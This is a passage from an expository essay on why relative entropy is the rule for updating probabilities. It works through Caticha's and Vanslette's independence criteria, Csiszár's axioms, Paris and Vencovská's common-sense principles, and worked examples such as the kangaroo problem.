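Σⱼ p(i, j) = P₁(i) for every i.

(Caticha's appendix prints this sum over the wrong index.) There is one constraint for each i, so there is one multiplier λ(i) for each i, and the best candidate satisfies f(p(i, j), q₁(i)q₂(j)) = λ(i). The second system must stay at q₂ and the two must remain independent, so the best candidate has to be P₁(i)q₂(j). This gives

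f(P₁(i)q₂(j), q₁(i)q₂(j)) = λ(i).

The right side does not contain j. On the left, going from one state j to another multiplies both arguments of f by the same number. So f must stay the same when both its arguments grow or shrink in proportion:

f(kp, kq) = f(p, q).

So f depends only on the ratio p/q, and we can write f(p, q) = u(p/q), where u is the same function as in Shore and Johnson's proof. Integrating u gives the ratio form, Σ q φ(p/q), with φ′ = u. (Caticha writes φ for u itself.)

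Minimising squared distance does not preserve independence. Suppose two machines fail independently with prior probabilities 1/2 and 1/4, and we learn only that the first probability is 0.6. The second machine's overall probability of failure stays at 1/4, but it becomes 0.29 if the first machine fails and 0.19 if it does not. This result satisfies Caticha's criterion as stated in words, because each machine has the probability it would have had in a separate analysis. It violates his formula, because the joint posterior is not a product. Caticha says that putting a criterion into mathematical form is a crucial part of specifying what it says, so we should hold him to the formula. The formula requires more than the argument about leaving out the rest of the world does.

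### The second criterion: news about both

Now let the news fix both distributions, at P₁ and P₂, and say nothing else. Each state of each system has its own constraint and multiplier. Write r₁(i) for P₁(i)/q₁(i) and r₂(j) for P₂(j)/q₂(j). The posterior must be P₁P₂, so

u(r₁(i)r₂(j)) = η₁(i) + η₂(j),

where η₁ and η₂ are the multipliers. If each system has a state whose probability the news leaves where it was, so that its ratio is 1, one can eliminate them and recover the equation that ended Shore and Johnson's proof:

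u(r₁r₂) = u(r₁) + u(r₂) − u(1).

This requires a system with at least three states. With only two, if one probability stays the same, so does the other. The equation then applies to two-state systems only because the same functional must be used for every problem.

The equation becomes a familiar one after a change of variable. Let h(t) = u(eᵗ) − u(1). Products turn into sums, and

h(s + t) = h(s) + h(t).

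Cauchy solved this equation in the nineteenth century. Applying it to a sum of n copies of t gives h(nt) = n h(t), and from this h(m/n) = (m/n) h(1) for every fraction, so on the rational numbers h is a straight line through the origin. Extending this to the irrational numbers requires a further condition, because the equation also has solutions so erratic that their graphs come arbitrarily close to every point of the plane. Vanslette (2017), in *Entropic Updating of Probability and Density Matrices*, lists three conditions, any one of which excludes them: h is continuous at a single point, nonnegative for small positive arguments, or bounded on some interval. Continuity at one point is enough because h(t + δ) − h(t) = h(δ) for every t, which makes h continuous everywhere.

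In this problem the condition requires no extra assumption, because u is the derivative of φ, and a derivative always has points where it is continuous. The argument is even shorter if φ is convex, because u then never decreases and so is bounded on every closed interval. In 2003 Caticha used three derivatives of φ, as Shore and Johnson had. The later proof needs only the first derivative, which Lagrange's method already uses.

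So h(t) = at for some constant a, and

u(r) = a log r + b, with b = u(1).

*The Inference Framework* (2022) compares different wordings of the independence axiom and reports that Skilling called his version "the crucial axiom, which reduces S to the entropic form".

### The leftover terms

Since u(p/q) is the derivative of F with respect to p, integrating gives

F(p, q) = a p log(p/q) + (b − a)p + c(q).

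Summed over the states, the last two terms are the same for every candidate, so they drop out and leave a Σ p log(p/q).

So far the proof has used only the condition that the score is flat at the best candidate, which is true at a minimum as well as a maximum, so the sign of a is still undetermined. If a were zero, all candidates would tie. Relative entropy is smallest at p = q, so a must be negative if maximising S is to keep the prior when there is no new information. If a were positive, an inspector with the prior (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) who had learned nothing would become certain that the component has one defect, or certain that it has two. Caticha sets a = −1, so that S is −D.

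Vanslette prefers to keep part of the middle term. He also ranks distributions that do not sum to 1 and treats normalisation as one more constraint. Without that constraint, maximising −Σ p log(p/q) gives p = q/e, so someone with no new information would divide every probability by e, about 2.718. Maximising −Σ (p log(p/q) − p) instead gives p = q. When the probabilities must sum to 1, both versions give the same posterior.

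### Where the logarithm comes from

News about one system led to the ratio form, and the logarithm appeared only with news about both. In fact every ratio-form functional passes the test when only one system has news. Let p be any joint candidate whose first marginal p₁ fits the news. For a convex φ, the average of φ is at least φ of the average, so for each i

Σⱼ q₂(j) φ(p(i, j)/(q₁(i)q₂(j))) ≥ φ(p₁(i)/q₁(i)),

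with equality when p(i, j) = p₁(i)q₂(j). Multiply by q₁(i) and add over i: the joint score of p is never below the score of p₁ in the first system alone, and the product p₁q₂ reaches it.

The best joint candidate is therefore the first system's own posterior times q₂. This holds for any information about the first system, whether it fixes the whole distribution or only a mean. The proof uses no derivatives. The same result holds for the sum of squares, the sum of square roots, and the rest of the order-α family, with their usual signs.

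Caticha's opening argument about ignoring the rest of the universe supports the ratio form but does not establish the logarithm. The rest of the universe is everything the engineer leaves out because she has no new information about it. A method that lets her leave it out only has to handle new information about one system correctly, and every ratio-form functional does that. Vanslette's verbal statement of the principle has the same gap. It requires only that new information about one system leave beliefs about the other unchanged, while his proof also covers the case where there is new information about both.

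The argument could be stretched to require that the engineer can also ignore a second machine on which someone else has a report. If she cares only about the probabilities for her own machine, this requirement still does not force the logarithm, because the sum of squares also meets it as long as no joint probability comes out negative. At the optimum of the sum of squares, p/q must be a function of i plus a function of j. The expression r₁(i) + r₂(j) − 1 has this form, where r₁ and r₂ are the ratios from updating each machine separately, and it gives each machine the same probabilities it would have had alone. But the sum of squares does not keep the two machines independent. If each machine has a prior failure probability of 1/2 and the reports raise these to 0.6 and 0.7, the probability that both fail comes out as 0.40 instead of the 0.42 that independence requires.

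There is a better argument for the product when the new information concerns both systems, although Caticha does not make it. Suppose the two reports arrive one after the other. After the first, every ratio-form functional gives the product P₁q₂. The second report concerns only the second machine, so the next posterior is P₁P₂, and independence is kept. If the reports arrive together, only relative entropy is guaranteed to give the same answer. With the sum of squares, a double failure has probability 0.42 in one case and 0.40 in the other, though the engineer has learned the same two facts and both still hold. Someone who uses the sum of squares has to explain why the result should depend on whether the reports arrive together.

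Caticha justifies the product by minimal updating. The prior had independence and the reports do not concern it, so the posterior keeps it. Whether that reason is good enough is a separate question, but the derivation of the logarithm depends on it and not on the need to leave things out.

### Coordinate invariance as a consequence

Shore and Johnson needed an axiom for changes of coordinates, and so did Caticha for many years. Caticha (2014), in *Towards an Informational Pragmatic Realism*, still lists three criteria, one of which is that the system of coordinates carries no information. The proof given here has only two because Vanslette found that the coordinate criterion was unnecessary, a discovery Caticha credits to him. By Vanslette's count, derivations of this type went from five criteria to four, then to three, before he reached two.

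If the derivative of the score satisfies f(kp, kq) = f(p, q), the selected posterior stays the same under a change of coordinates, because such a change multiplies both densities by a common factor. In Caticha's proof, the factor k comes from adding an independent system about which there is no new information. Adding it splits each state of the first system into several, in fixed proportions, which multiplies p and q by a common factor just as a change of coordinates does.

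For a continuous variable, we divide the line into small cells of width Δx. Each cell has candidate probability p(x)Δx and prior probability q(x)Δx, so the widths cancel in their ratio. As the cells shrink, the sum becomes ∫ p(x) log(p(x)/q(x)) dx, which has the same value in all coordinates.

Vanslette starts more generally. He lets the derivative of the score depend on the state itself as well as on its two probabilities, which would allow a functional to weight errors about some states more heavily than errors about others. When the information concerns only the first system, the derivative cannot vary with the state of the second, and vice versa, so it can depend only on the two probabilities. For information about both systems, he obtains an equation whose solution is a₁ log p + a₂ log q, with two separate constants. Requiring the probabilities to stay the same when there is no new information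 sets a₂ = −a₁.

The same demand makes the proof work for finite lists of states, where Shore and Johnson's original axioms failed. A method that ignores the prior and always maximises −Σ p log p would move the second system to a uniform distribution without any new information about it, whereas Caticha's criterion requires that system to stay at q₂. Coordinate invariance therefore follows from independence together with the axiom that Johnson and Shore added in 1983, which Caticha's formula contains, and not from independence alone.

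Vanslette also applies the two criteria to density matrices, which replace probability distributions in quantum mechanics. He obtains the functional Tr(ρ log ρ − ρ log σ), where ρ is the candidate and σ is the prior. Umegaki had already introduced it as a quantum relative entropy. Updating with this functional leaves σ unchanged when there is no new information. If the two matrices commute, the functional reduces to ordinary relative entropy.

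### Bayes' rule as a special case

In 2003 Caticha thought that Bayes' theorem was for updating on data and relative entropy was for updating on constraints, and that in general it made no sense to swap them. He later treated data as a constraint, which made Bayes' rule a special case of updating with relative entropy. He notes that P. M. Williams had derived Bayes' rule from relative entropy in 1980, in work that he thinks received too little credit.

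The step that makes this possible is to begin before the data arrive. Let θ be the thing one wants to know and x the result of a test. At the start both are unknown, so the prior is a joint distribution,

q(x, θ) = q(θ)q(x|θ).

The factor q(x|θ), which statisticians call the likelihood, is part of the prior. Then the result comes in and is x′. The news is that p(x) is 1 at x′ and 0 elsewhere. This leaves p(θ|x′) completely open, since any distribution for θ is compatible with the observed x′. The logarithm splits the score as it did for subsets of states, into a part that depends only on p(x) and the average of D(p(θ|x)||q(θ|x)) under p(x). The news fixes the first part. The second is smallest, at zero, if p(θ|x′) equals q(θ|x′). Hence

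P(θ) = q(θ|x′) = q(θ)q(x′|θ)/q(x′),

which is Bayes' rule.

For example, a component comes from line A with probability 0.8 and from line B with probability 0.2. Five percent of A's components are defective, and 20 percent of B's are. The joint prior therefore gives 0.04 to a defective component from each line. If the inspector finds the component defective, she rules out the non-defective cases, leaving even odds between the lines. Suppose instead that the light is poor and she can only say that the component is defective with probability 0.9. The same calculation still works. She keeps the probabilities for the lines conditional on each result and takes their weighted average, which gives line B a probability of 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.174, or about 0.47. Philosophers call this extension of Bayes' rule Jeffrey's rule.

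Bayes' rule can be derived without the logarithm. Caticha himself points out that the first criterion is enough, because an observation is information that certain states have probability zero, and the criterion requires probabilities conditional on the remaining states to stay the same. The inequality for ratio-form functionals also gives the result. If q₂(j) is replaced by a probability that depends on i, the inequality shows that information about one variable should leave the other's conditional probabilities unchanged. So the sum of squares also gives Bayes' rule, as does every other member of the family with a positive order. The reversed divergence is an exception. It becomes infinite when a state with positive prior probability gets probability zero, so after an observation it is infinite for every candidate and cannot rank them. A method of updating should agree with Bayes' rule,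 but this agreement is no reason to prefer relative entropy to the sum of squares.

### Features that cannot all survive

Under minimal updating, a person keeps whatever the new information does not concern, but this rule is less definite than it sounds. The inspector, for example, has learned that the mean number of defects is 1.25 and has moved to (1/4, 1/4, 1/2). A second report then puts the probability of two defects at 0.4. Updating by relative entropy gives (0.3, 0.3, 0.4), which lowers the mean to 1.1, even though the two reports are compatible, since (0.15, 0.45, 0.4) satisfies both. If the reports had come in the opposite order, the result would have been about (0.28, 0.19, 0.53), which has a mean of 1.25 but no longer gives two defects a probability of 0.4.

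The method preserved the odds between zero and one defect but not the mean. Caticha's answer is that a constraint allows every distribution that satisfies it, so imposing only the new constraint allows distributions that violate the old one. If the old report still holds, the inspector must impose both constraints together. This rule is workable, but it requires her to decide what remains valid before she applies the principle.

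Caticha's 2003 paper contains a harder case. Suppose two systems are correlated under the prior, and we then learn only that they are independent. By the same reasoning as before, each system's own probabilities should stay the same, so the posterior should be the product of the prior's marginals. Minimizing relative entropy gives a different posterior. For example, if the prior gives probability 0.3 to two machines both failing, 0.1 to each failing alone and 0.5 to neither failing, then each machine fails with probability 0.4. Among independent distributions, the one closest to this prior by relative entropy has each machine failing with probability 0.326, so both machines look more reliable even though we learned only about their correlation.

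The reversed divergence handles this case correctly. For a product candidate p₁p₂ it equals a constant minus Σ q₁ log p₁ minus Σ q₂ log p₂, where q₁ and q₂ are now the marginals of the correlated prior, and each of the last two terms is smallest when the candidate's marginal equals the prior's. Caticha proves that, among ratio-form functionals, only the reversed divergence and its equivalents have this property for every prior. But the reversed divergence fails the original criterion, because it makes independent machines correlated when there are reports on both. He found the two demands equally compelling, and concluded in 2003 that no general theory of updating could satisfy both. He preferred to keep independence because it had proved so useful in physics, while keeping the marginals did not seem "nearly as useful".

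The 2021 paper presents relative entropy as the unique, universally applicable tool for updating, and does not mention the example. Shore and Johnson could exclude the example because its candidate distributions do not form a convex set, since a mixture of two product distributions is usually correlated. Caticha can't exclude it on those grounds because he allows constraints of any form.

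## Derivations that assume no functional

Shore and Johnson assume that the posterior minimises some functional, and Caticha arrives at one by assuming that we rank all distributions by preference. But a rule can select a posterior without scoring the candidates, for instance by averaging them. For the two machines with reported failure probabilities of 0.6 and 0.7, averaging would give a double failure a probability of 0.45, halfway between the lowest and highest possible values. Around 1990 the information theorist Imre Csiszár and the logicians Jeff Paris and Alena Vencovská independently proved theorems that start from selection rules of any kind.

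### Csiszár's axioms

Csiszár published his theorems in *Why Least Squares and Maximum Entropy?* (1991) and summarised them in a survey, *Axiomatic Characterizations of Information Measures* (2008). A rule, for him, is anything that takes a prior q and information I and returns a distribution q∘I that fits I. The information must consist of linear constraints, which fix weighted sums of the probabilities, such as a mean or the total probability of a subset. There must be at least five states, and every probability must be positive, before and after. The survey lists five axioms:

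- Regularity has four parts. If the prior fits the information, it stays. If q∘I happens to fit further information J as well, then q∘(I and J) = q∘I. For every distribution p other than q, there is exactly one single-constraint problem to which p is the answer. And the posterior varies continuously with the set of candidates.
- Locality concerns a subset S whose total probability is fixed. If every constraint concerns either S alone or the other states alone, the posterior probabilities in S depend only on the constraints on S and the prior probabilities in S.
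- Transitivity requires q∘(I and J) = (q∘I)∘(I and J). Updating on I first, and then on everything, gives the same result as updating on everything at once.
- Semisymmetry applies when the only information is the total probability of two states. If their prior probabilities were equal, their posterior probabilities are equal too.
- Weak scaling applies to the same kind of information. The two states share the new total in proportion to their prior probabilities.

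Regularity and locality are enough to produce a functional, and it comes out as a sum over states straight away. Csiszár proves that a rule satisfies both if and only if it minimises some sum

Σ fₖ(pₖ, qₖ),

where each fₖ is zero at pₖ = qₖ and never negative, and the sum meets some conditions on smoothness and shape.

It is easiest to see where this functional comes from with positive numbers that need not add up to 1, such as the brightness of the points in an image. By the third part of regularity, each p other than q is the answer to exactly one problem with a single constraint, Σ aᵢpᵢ = b. If the rule minimised a known functional, Lagrange's method would make the coefficients aᵢ proportional to its derivatives at p. Here we know the coefficients and want the functional. Freeze every number except pᵢ and pⱼ at its selected value. By the second part of regularity, the selection does not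 change. By locality, it cannot depend on the frozen numbers, so aᵢ/aⱼ depends only on the two states i and j. For any third state k, this ratio is also aᵢ/aₖ divided by aⱼ/aₖ. Holding pₖ fixed, we get

aᵢ/aⱼ = gᵢ(pᵢ)/gⱼ(pⱼ).

So the coefficients are proportional to g₁(p₁), g₂(p₂) and so on, which are the partial derivatives of a sum of functions that each depend on one probability. Integrating them gives the functional.

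The assumption that updating optimises something is therefore weaker than it looks. The derivation relies mostly on the second part of regularity, the requirement that ruling out candidates one would not have chosen anyway does not change the choice. The third part mainly keeps the rule smooth and is harder to defend as a requirement of reason.

### Relative entropy without a product axiom

Weak scaling restricts the sum to the ratio form Σ qφ(p/q), where φ is strictly convex and infinitely steep at zero. The steepness comes from Csiszár's requirement that probabilities be positive. This requirement excludes the sum of squares, because minimizing it can give zero probabilities. It also means that the theorem doesn't cover observations, which set some probabilities to zero.

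Weak scaling is a small part of Shore and Johnson's subset independence, and even combined with locality it allows functionals that subset independence rules out. For example, D(p||q) + D(q||p) satisfies both of Csiszár's conditions but fails subset independence, because the probabilities conditional on a subset can change with the subset's total probability.

Even this small part is open to the kind of counterexample Hunter discusses. Someone must choose between two doors, one hiding a tiger and the other a princess. The probability that the tiger is behind door 1 rises from 0.5 to 0.8, perhaps because the chooser hears growling. Weak scaling leaves the odds between "tiger behind door 1, chooses door 1" and "tiger behind door 1, chooses door 2" unchanged. But the chooser acts on what she believes, so she is now less likely to choose door 1 even if the tiger is there. As with Skyrms's coin,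 the example works by adding a fact that the constraint leaves out, here a change in the chooser's beliefs.

Transitivity restricts the sum in another direction. A regular and local rule satisfies it if and only if the functional has the form

Σ [φₖ(pₖ) − φₖ(qₖ) − φₖ′(qₖ)(pₖ − qₖ)],

with the sum of the φₖ strictly convex. Mathematicians call this a Bregman distance. Each term is the gap between a curve at pₖ and the tangent drawn at qₖ. Taking φ(p) = p² gives the squared distance (p − q)², and φ(p) = p log p gives p log(p/q) − p + q, which adds up to relative entropy.

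Bregman distances satisfy transitivity because they obey a version of Pythagoras's theorem. If P is the posterior, every candidate p satisfies

d(p, q) = d(p, P) + d(P, q).

The last term is the same for all candidates, so relative entropy from q and relative entropy from P rank them in the same order, even if further information rules some of them out. In the inspector's original problem, the relative entropy of the candidate (0.15, 0.45, 0.4) from the prior was 0.272. This is the sum of the candidate's relative entropy from the posterior (1/4, 1/4, 1/2), which is 0.099, and the posterior's relative entropy from the prior, which is 0.173.

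Together, the two axioms leave only relative entropy. The derivative of a Bregman term with respect to p is φ′(p) − φ′(q), and for a ratio-form functional it must depend on p/q alone. This happens only when φ′ is logarithmic, so φ′(p) = a log p + b. Csiszár thus characterises relative entropy by regularity, locality, transitivity and weak scaling, without an axiom about independent systems.

These axioms then imply strong system independence, by a more precise version of the earlier argument about two reports that arrive one after the other. Let the prior be q₁q₂, with information I₁ about the first system and I₂ about the second. Updating on I₁ gives P₁q₂, and then updating on I₂ gives P₁P₂. Since P₁P₂ still satisfies I₁, regularity implies that updating P₁q₂ on both together also gives P₁P₂. By transitivity, so does updating q₁q₂ on both together.

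The sum of squares gave the engineer different answers depending on whether she used the reports one at a time or together, which violates transitivity. Anyone who accepts ratio-form functionals and regularity but rejects the product has to give up transitivity.

One can give up transitivity, which treats the first posterior as a complete replacement for the prior and the first report, as long as that report still holds. Someone could instead keep the original prior and every report still in force, and always update that prior on all the reports at once. The sum of squares then gives her a single definite answer. But her current probabilities no longer determine how she should respond to new information. Two people with identical beliefs and identical standing reports could react differently to the next report because they started from different priors.

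### What survives without weak scaling

Csiszár also lets the unknowns be positive numbers with no fixed total, or numbers of either sign. In these settings, other invariance conditions can replace weak scaling. Scale invariance means that multiplying the prior and the candidates by the same positive factor multiplies the answer by that factor. Translation invariance means that adding the same constant to every component of the prior and the candidates adds it to every component of the answer.

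| Axioms added to regularity and locality | Unknowns | What the rule minimises |
|---|---|---|
| Weak scaling | probabilities or positive numbers | a ratio-form functional |
| Transitivity | any of the three kinds | a Bregman distance |
| Transitivity and weak scaling | probabilities or positive numbers | relative entropy |
| Transitivity, semisymmetry, scale invariance | positive numbers | one of a family with index β ≤ 1 |
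| Transitivity, semisymmetry, scale and translation invariance | numbers of either sign | squared distance |

The family with index β consists of the sums of

(q^β − p^β)/β + q^(β−1)(p − q).

The index β is different from the order α. At β = 1 this expression is zero for every candidate, so Csiszár defines that case separately as relative entropy, the limit of the expression divided by 1 − β. As β approaches 0, the expression tends to log(q/p) + p/q − 1, whose sum is the Itakura–Saito distance. Csiszár credits Jones and Byrne with an early success in reconstructing spectra with β = 1/m.

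The last row is the method of least squares, which Csiszár considers the best rule for numbers of either sign. He also describes a second route to both methods, in which an axiom of "product consistency" leads to maximum entropy and one of "sum consistency" leads to least squares. For a double failure of the two machines, minimising the sum of squares adds a part for each machine and gives 0.40, whereas relative entropy multiplies 0.6 by 0.7 and gives 0.42. Adding is natural for measurements that can be negative, but the probabilities of independent events multiply. Product consistency builds in this multiplication, so it assumes about as much as strong system independence does.

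### Paris and Vencovská's principles of common sense

In *What You See Is What You Get*, Paris (2014) recalls that the project began in the 1980s with expert systems, programs meant to take over the work of medical specialists. A doctor might supply some probabilities for diseases and symptoms but never a complete distribution, so the program needed a way to fill in the rest. Paris and Vencovská collected principles that any sensible way of doing this should satisfy, and found to their surprise that only maximum entropy satisfied them all. Others accused them of inventing the principles to get that result, which Paris denies.

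They work with a finite list of propositions, such as "the valve fails" and "the circuit fails". Each way of making all of them true or false is a state, so k propositions give 2ᵏ states. The agent's knowledge K is a set of linear constraints on the probabilities, and an inference process is any rule that selects one distribution satisfying K. Landes (2015), in *Maximum Entropy and Inductive Logic II*, gives the principles in this form:

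- Renaming: the names of the states do not matter.
- Irrelevance: knowledge about unrelated propositions does not change a conclusion.
- Obstinacy: learning something one's probabilities already satisfy changes nothing.
- Relativisation: if K fixes the probability of a proposition, knowledge about the states where it is false does not affect the probabilities of the states where it is true.
- Independence: two propositions are independent given a third if K contains nothing to connect them.
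- Continuity: a small change in the set of candidates makes only a small change in the answer.

The theorem states that an inference process satisfying all six conditions, for closed and convex sets of candidates, must maximise −Σ p log p. Linear constraints always give such sets. Obstinacy restates the second part of Csiszár's regularity, and relativisation is close to his locality. Paris and Vencovská (2001), in *Common Sense and Stochastic Independence*, later extended the result to polynomial constraints, which can express the independence of two propositions, and to any constraints whose solutions form a closed set. Wilmers (2015), in *A Foundational Approach to Generalising the Maximum Entropy Inference Process*, thinks the philosophical case is clearest for linear equations.

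This theorem has no prior. In effect, it starts from equal probabilities for all states, though a finer list of states can sometimes stand in for an unequal prior. The inspector's prior of (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) becomes four equally probable states if two of them represent no defects. Maximising entropy with a mean of 1.25 then gives the four states probabilities of 1/8, 1/8, 1/4 and 1/2. Adding the two no-defect states together gives (1/4, 1/4, 1/2), the same posterior he got from relative entropy.

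### Irrelevant information

Adamčík and Wilmers, in *The Irrelevant Information Principle for Collective Probabilistic Reasoning*, state the irrelevance principle for two lists that share no propositions. If K₁ is knowledge about the first list and K₂ is knowledge about the second, then any sentence about the first list must get the same probability from K₁ and K₂ together as from K₁ alone. In their example, an expert's opinion about an electric circuit should not affect the probability that a valve fails.

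The irrelevance principle constrains only the marginals. Jaeger (2013), in *Measure Selection*, distinguishes it from what he calls strong independence, which requires the joint selection to be the product of the separate ones. Strong independence implies irrelevance, but the converse is not obvious, because correlated distributions can have the same marginals as the product.

Still, Paris and Vencovská's irrelevance principle rules out minimising the sum of squares. That method leaves each system's probabilities alone as long as no joint probability would have to be negative, but the principle allows no exceptions. Suppose a component can have 0, 1 or 2 defects, all equally probable at first, and we learn that the mean is 1.25. Minimising the sum of squares gives (0.208, 0.333, 0.458). Now we also learn that an unrelated machine fails with probability 0.9. To keep the component's probabilities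 the same, the method would have to give "no defects and no failure" a negative probability. With that probability held at zero, the component's probabilities change to (0.22, 0.31, 0.47). Adamčík and Wilmers report that the principle plays a crucial part in the 1990 proof, and that almost every commonly used inference process other than maximum entropy violates it.

### The independence principle

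The independence principle explicitly requires probabilities to multiply. Suppose K specifies only that a proposition C has probability c and that A and B have probabilities a and b conditional on C. Then the probability of A and B together, conditional on C, must be ab. If C is certain and A and B are the failures of the two machines, the probability that both fail must be 0.42.

The third proposition may look like a needless complication, but the principle would be too weak without it. Suppose for the moment that the process minimises a sum Σ F(p), and let f be the derivative of F. Write x for the probability that A, B and C are all true, w for the probability that C is true and A and B are false, and y and z for the two cases in which C is true and just one of A and B is. At the optimum

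f(x) + f(w) = f(y) + f(z),

and the principle requires this whenever xw = yz. Since c can have any value, x, w, y and z can be any positive numbers with xw = yz and a total of at most 1. So f(x) + f(w) depends only on the product xw, and a continuous f must be a logarithm times a constant, plus another constant. If C were always certain, the four numbers would always add up to 1, and other functions would pass. One of them is

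F(p) = p log p − p²/2 + p³/3.

It is convex, and minimising its sum gives exactly 0.42 for the two machines and the right product for any other pair of propositions with known probabilities. Csiszár reports a similar gap in the theory of entropy as a measure of uncertainty, where additivity for pairs of two-state systems does not determine the formula but additivity for a three-state system paired with a two-state system does.

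Shore and Johnson's strong system independence requires the product for systems of any size and for any separate information, including a mean that leaves each system's distribution undetermined. Paris and Vencovská assume it only for two propositions whose conditional probabilities K has already fixed, and they derive the rest. This is still the same kind of assumption, so a critic who sees no reason to choose 0.42 from the range between 0.3 and 0.6 will reject their principle too.

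Paris (1998), in *Common sense and maximum entropy*, argues that one principle can replace the whole list. Shortening the list doesn't weaken the assumptions. Maximum entropy satisfies strong system independence for uniform priors, so any set of principles that leaves only maximum entropy must imply it for those priors. The principles can only help if they are easier to accept than the product itself. Hosni and Paris (2005), in *Rationality As Conformity*, suggest that the principles seem like common sense because people who follow them end up with similar probabilities. That may explain their appeal, but people would agree just as much if they all adopted any other rule.

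### Averaging the candidates

The centre of mass rule, which averages all the candidate distributions, needs no functional. Jaeger shows that a Bayesian who treats the true distribution as unknown, regards all distributions as equally probable and conditions on the constraints arrives at this average. But the rule violates obstinacy, irrelevance and independence, and satisfies only relativisation among the principles Jaeger checks.

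Jaeger thinks this counts against the principles. If we learn that a coin lands heads with a probability between 0.6 and 0.9, maximum entropy gives 0.6, the value in that range nearest to 1/2, whereas averaging gives 0.75. He finds 0.75 more sensible, because the range probably came from someone who tossed the coin many times and put a margin of error around the observed frequency.

Paris considers a similar case. Someone with no information about a coin gives heads a probability of 1/2. They then add to their knowledge that heads is at least as probable as tails, which they already believed. Critics of maximum entropy would raise the probability to 3/4, the middle of the range from 1/2 to 1. Paris replies that the probabilities are degrees of belief, not estimates of a true value, and that acknowledging what one already believes is no reason to change them. Shore and Johnson could not give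 this reply, because they treat the posterior as an estimate.

Paris and Vencovská also require K to contain all the agent's relevant knowledge. Jaeger's story about the tosses is extra knowledge, and including it would change the problem. The Bayesian also makes an extra assumption by weighting all distributions equally, and the results depend on what else is in the language. If we add one unrelated proposition about the coin, such as "it is a quarter", and again weight all distributions equally, the answer falls from 0.75 to about 0.73.

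Unrelated additions to a problem don't change what maximum entropy infers, but describing the same problem differently can. Halpern and Koller, in *Representation Dependence in Probabilistic Inference*, give the example of an object about which we know nothing. If "colourful" is a basic proposition, its probability is 1/2. If it means "red or blue or green", with each colour a separate proposition, it is true in seven of the eight states and its probability is 7/8. They prove that any inference procedure that treats propositions as independent by default, even in a weak sense, must depend on the description in this way. Relative entropy avoids the discrepancy if the prior is carried over from one description to the other, but then the prior has to come from somewhere else.

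## What other functionals do to two independent systems

An engineer is waiting for deliveries from two independent suppliers. Each delivery will be on time or late, and she initially assigns probability 1/4 to each of the four combinations. She then learns that the first will be on time with probability 0.8 and the second with probability 0.7. Updating with relative entropy multiplies these probabilities to get the joint probabilities, as strong system independence requires. Other functionals combine them differently, and with only four combinations, we can work out the results by hand.

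### Two deliveries that can never both be late

Let x be the probability that both deliveries are on time. The two reports then determine the rest of the table:

| | Second on time | Second late |
|---|---|---|
| First on time | x | 0.8 − x |
| First late | 0.7 − x | x − 0.5 |

No entry can be negative, so x lies between 0.5 and 0.7. As with Paris and Vencovská's two propositions, if the functional is a sum of terms F(p) and f is the derivative of F, the best x makes f add up to the same total on both diagonals:

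f(x) + f(x − 0.5) = f(0.8 − x) + f(0.7 − x).

For relative entropy with a uniform prior, f is a logarithm plus a constant, so the condition becomes x(x − 0.5) = (0.8 − x)(0.7 − x). The x² terms cancel, so x = 0.56 and the four probabilities are 0.56, 0.24, 0.14 and 0.06.

For the sum of squares, f(p) = 2p. The condition is 2x − 0.5 = 1.5 − 2x, so x = 0.5, and the four probabilities are 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0. The engineer would conclude that the two deliveries can never both be late. If the first were late, she would be certain that the second would be on time, though she had heard only that it had a 70 percent chance. If both were late, she could not apply Bayes' rule, because she would have to divide by a probability of zero.

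The same thing happens with other numbers. For two yes/no systems with a uniform prior, the sum of squares gives "both late" a probability equal to half the sum of the two probabilities of lateness, minus 1/4. If the suppliers are reliable enough that those two probabilities add up to less than 1/2, the formula is negative and the method sets the probability of a double delay to zero.

Maximising the sum of square roots or the sum of logarithms errs in the other direction. The probability of a double delay is 0.076 with square roots and 0.086 with logarithms, instead of 0.06.

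In the inspector's case with a mean of 1.7, the sum of squares assigned zero probability to a state of a single system. *Introduction to Logical Entropy and its Relationship to Shannon Entropy* (2021) gives another example, in which the average throw of a die is 5 and the sum of squares assigns zero probability to the first two faces. According to the same work, the sum of squares is the only alternative to Shannon's entropy that Jaynes considers.

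### The kangaroo problem

In 1984 Steve Gull and John Skilling posed a puzzle that has become the standard test case. One third of kangaroos have blue eyes and one third are left-handed. What share are both? *Kangaroos in Cambridge* (2022) recounts how one of its authors heard a version of the puzzle from Gull and Skilling in 1987. He multiplied the two fractions, and they told him he had applied the maximum entropy principle.

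If z is the share with both traits, then 1/3 − z have blue eyes only, 1/3 − z are left-handed only, and 1/3 + z have neither trait. The same condition as before gives

f(z) + f(1/3 + z) = 2f(1/3 − z).

For relative entropy this is z(1/3 + z) = (1/3 − z)², so z = 1/9. For the sum of squares it is 4z = 1/3, so z = 1/12. The sum of logarithms gives 4z² + z/3 − 1/9 = 0, whose positive solution is (√17 − 1)/24, or about 0.130. The equation for square roots is easiest to solve numerically.

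| Functional | Share with both traits | Left-handed share of blue-eyed kangaroos |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of squares, minimised | 0.083 | 25% |
| Relative entropy, minimised | 0.111 | 33% |
| Sum of square roots, maximised | 0.122 | 37% |
| Sum of logarithms, maximised | 0.130 | 39% |

A third of all kangaroos are left-handed, so eye colour is irrelevant to handedness only in the second row. In the physics lectures *The Principle of Maximum Entropy*, BenZvi prefers 1/9 because the data favour neither a positive nor a negative correlation. A Bayesian who starts with a prior over all the possible tables may get a different answer.

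We can see where the correlations come from by starting at the independent table and asking whether a small change improves it. Suppose the two traits have probabilities a and b. For a functional of order α, the derivatives on one diagonal minus those on the other come to a constant times

(a^(α−1) − (1−a)^(α−1)) (b^(α−1) − (1−b)^(α−1)).

This is zero if α = 1, so the independent table is already best. For any other α, it is zero only if one of the traits has probability 1/2, and otherwise some correlation improves the score. If both traits have probability below 1/2, α above 1 makes them occur together too rarely, and α below 1 too often.

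Other versions of the puzzle follow this pattern. In *Kangaroos in Cambridge*, a quarter of the animals are left-handed and a third are blue-eyed. The sum of squares gives 1/24 as the share with both traits, half the 1/12 that independence would give. Nuclear TALENT's *Assigning probabilities (II)*, part of an online physics course, uses Scandinavians instead, 70 percent of them blond and 10 percent left-handed. The sum of logarithms gives 5.3 percent with both traits, instead of 7 percent, so left-handers are less often blond than other people. Maximising −Σ p² log p makes every left-hander blond.

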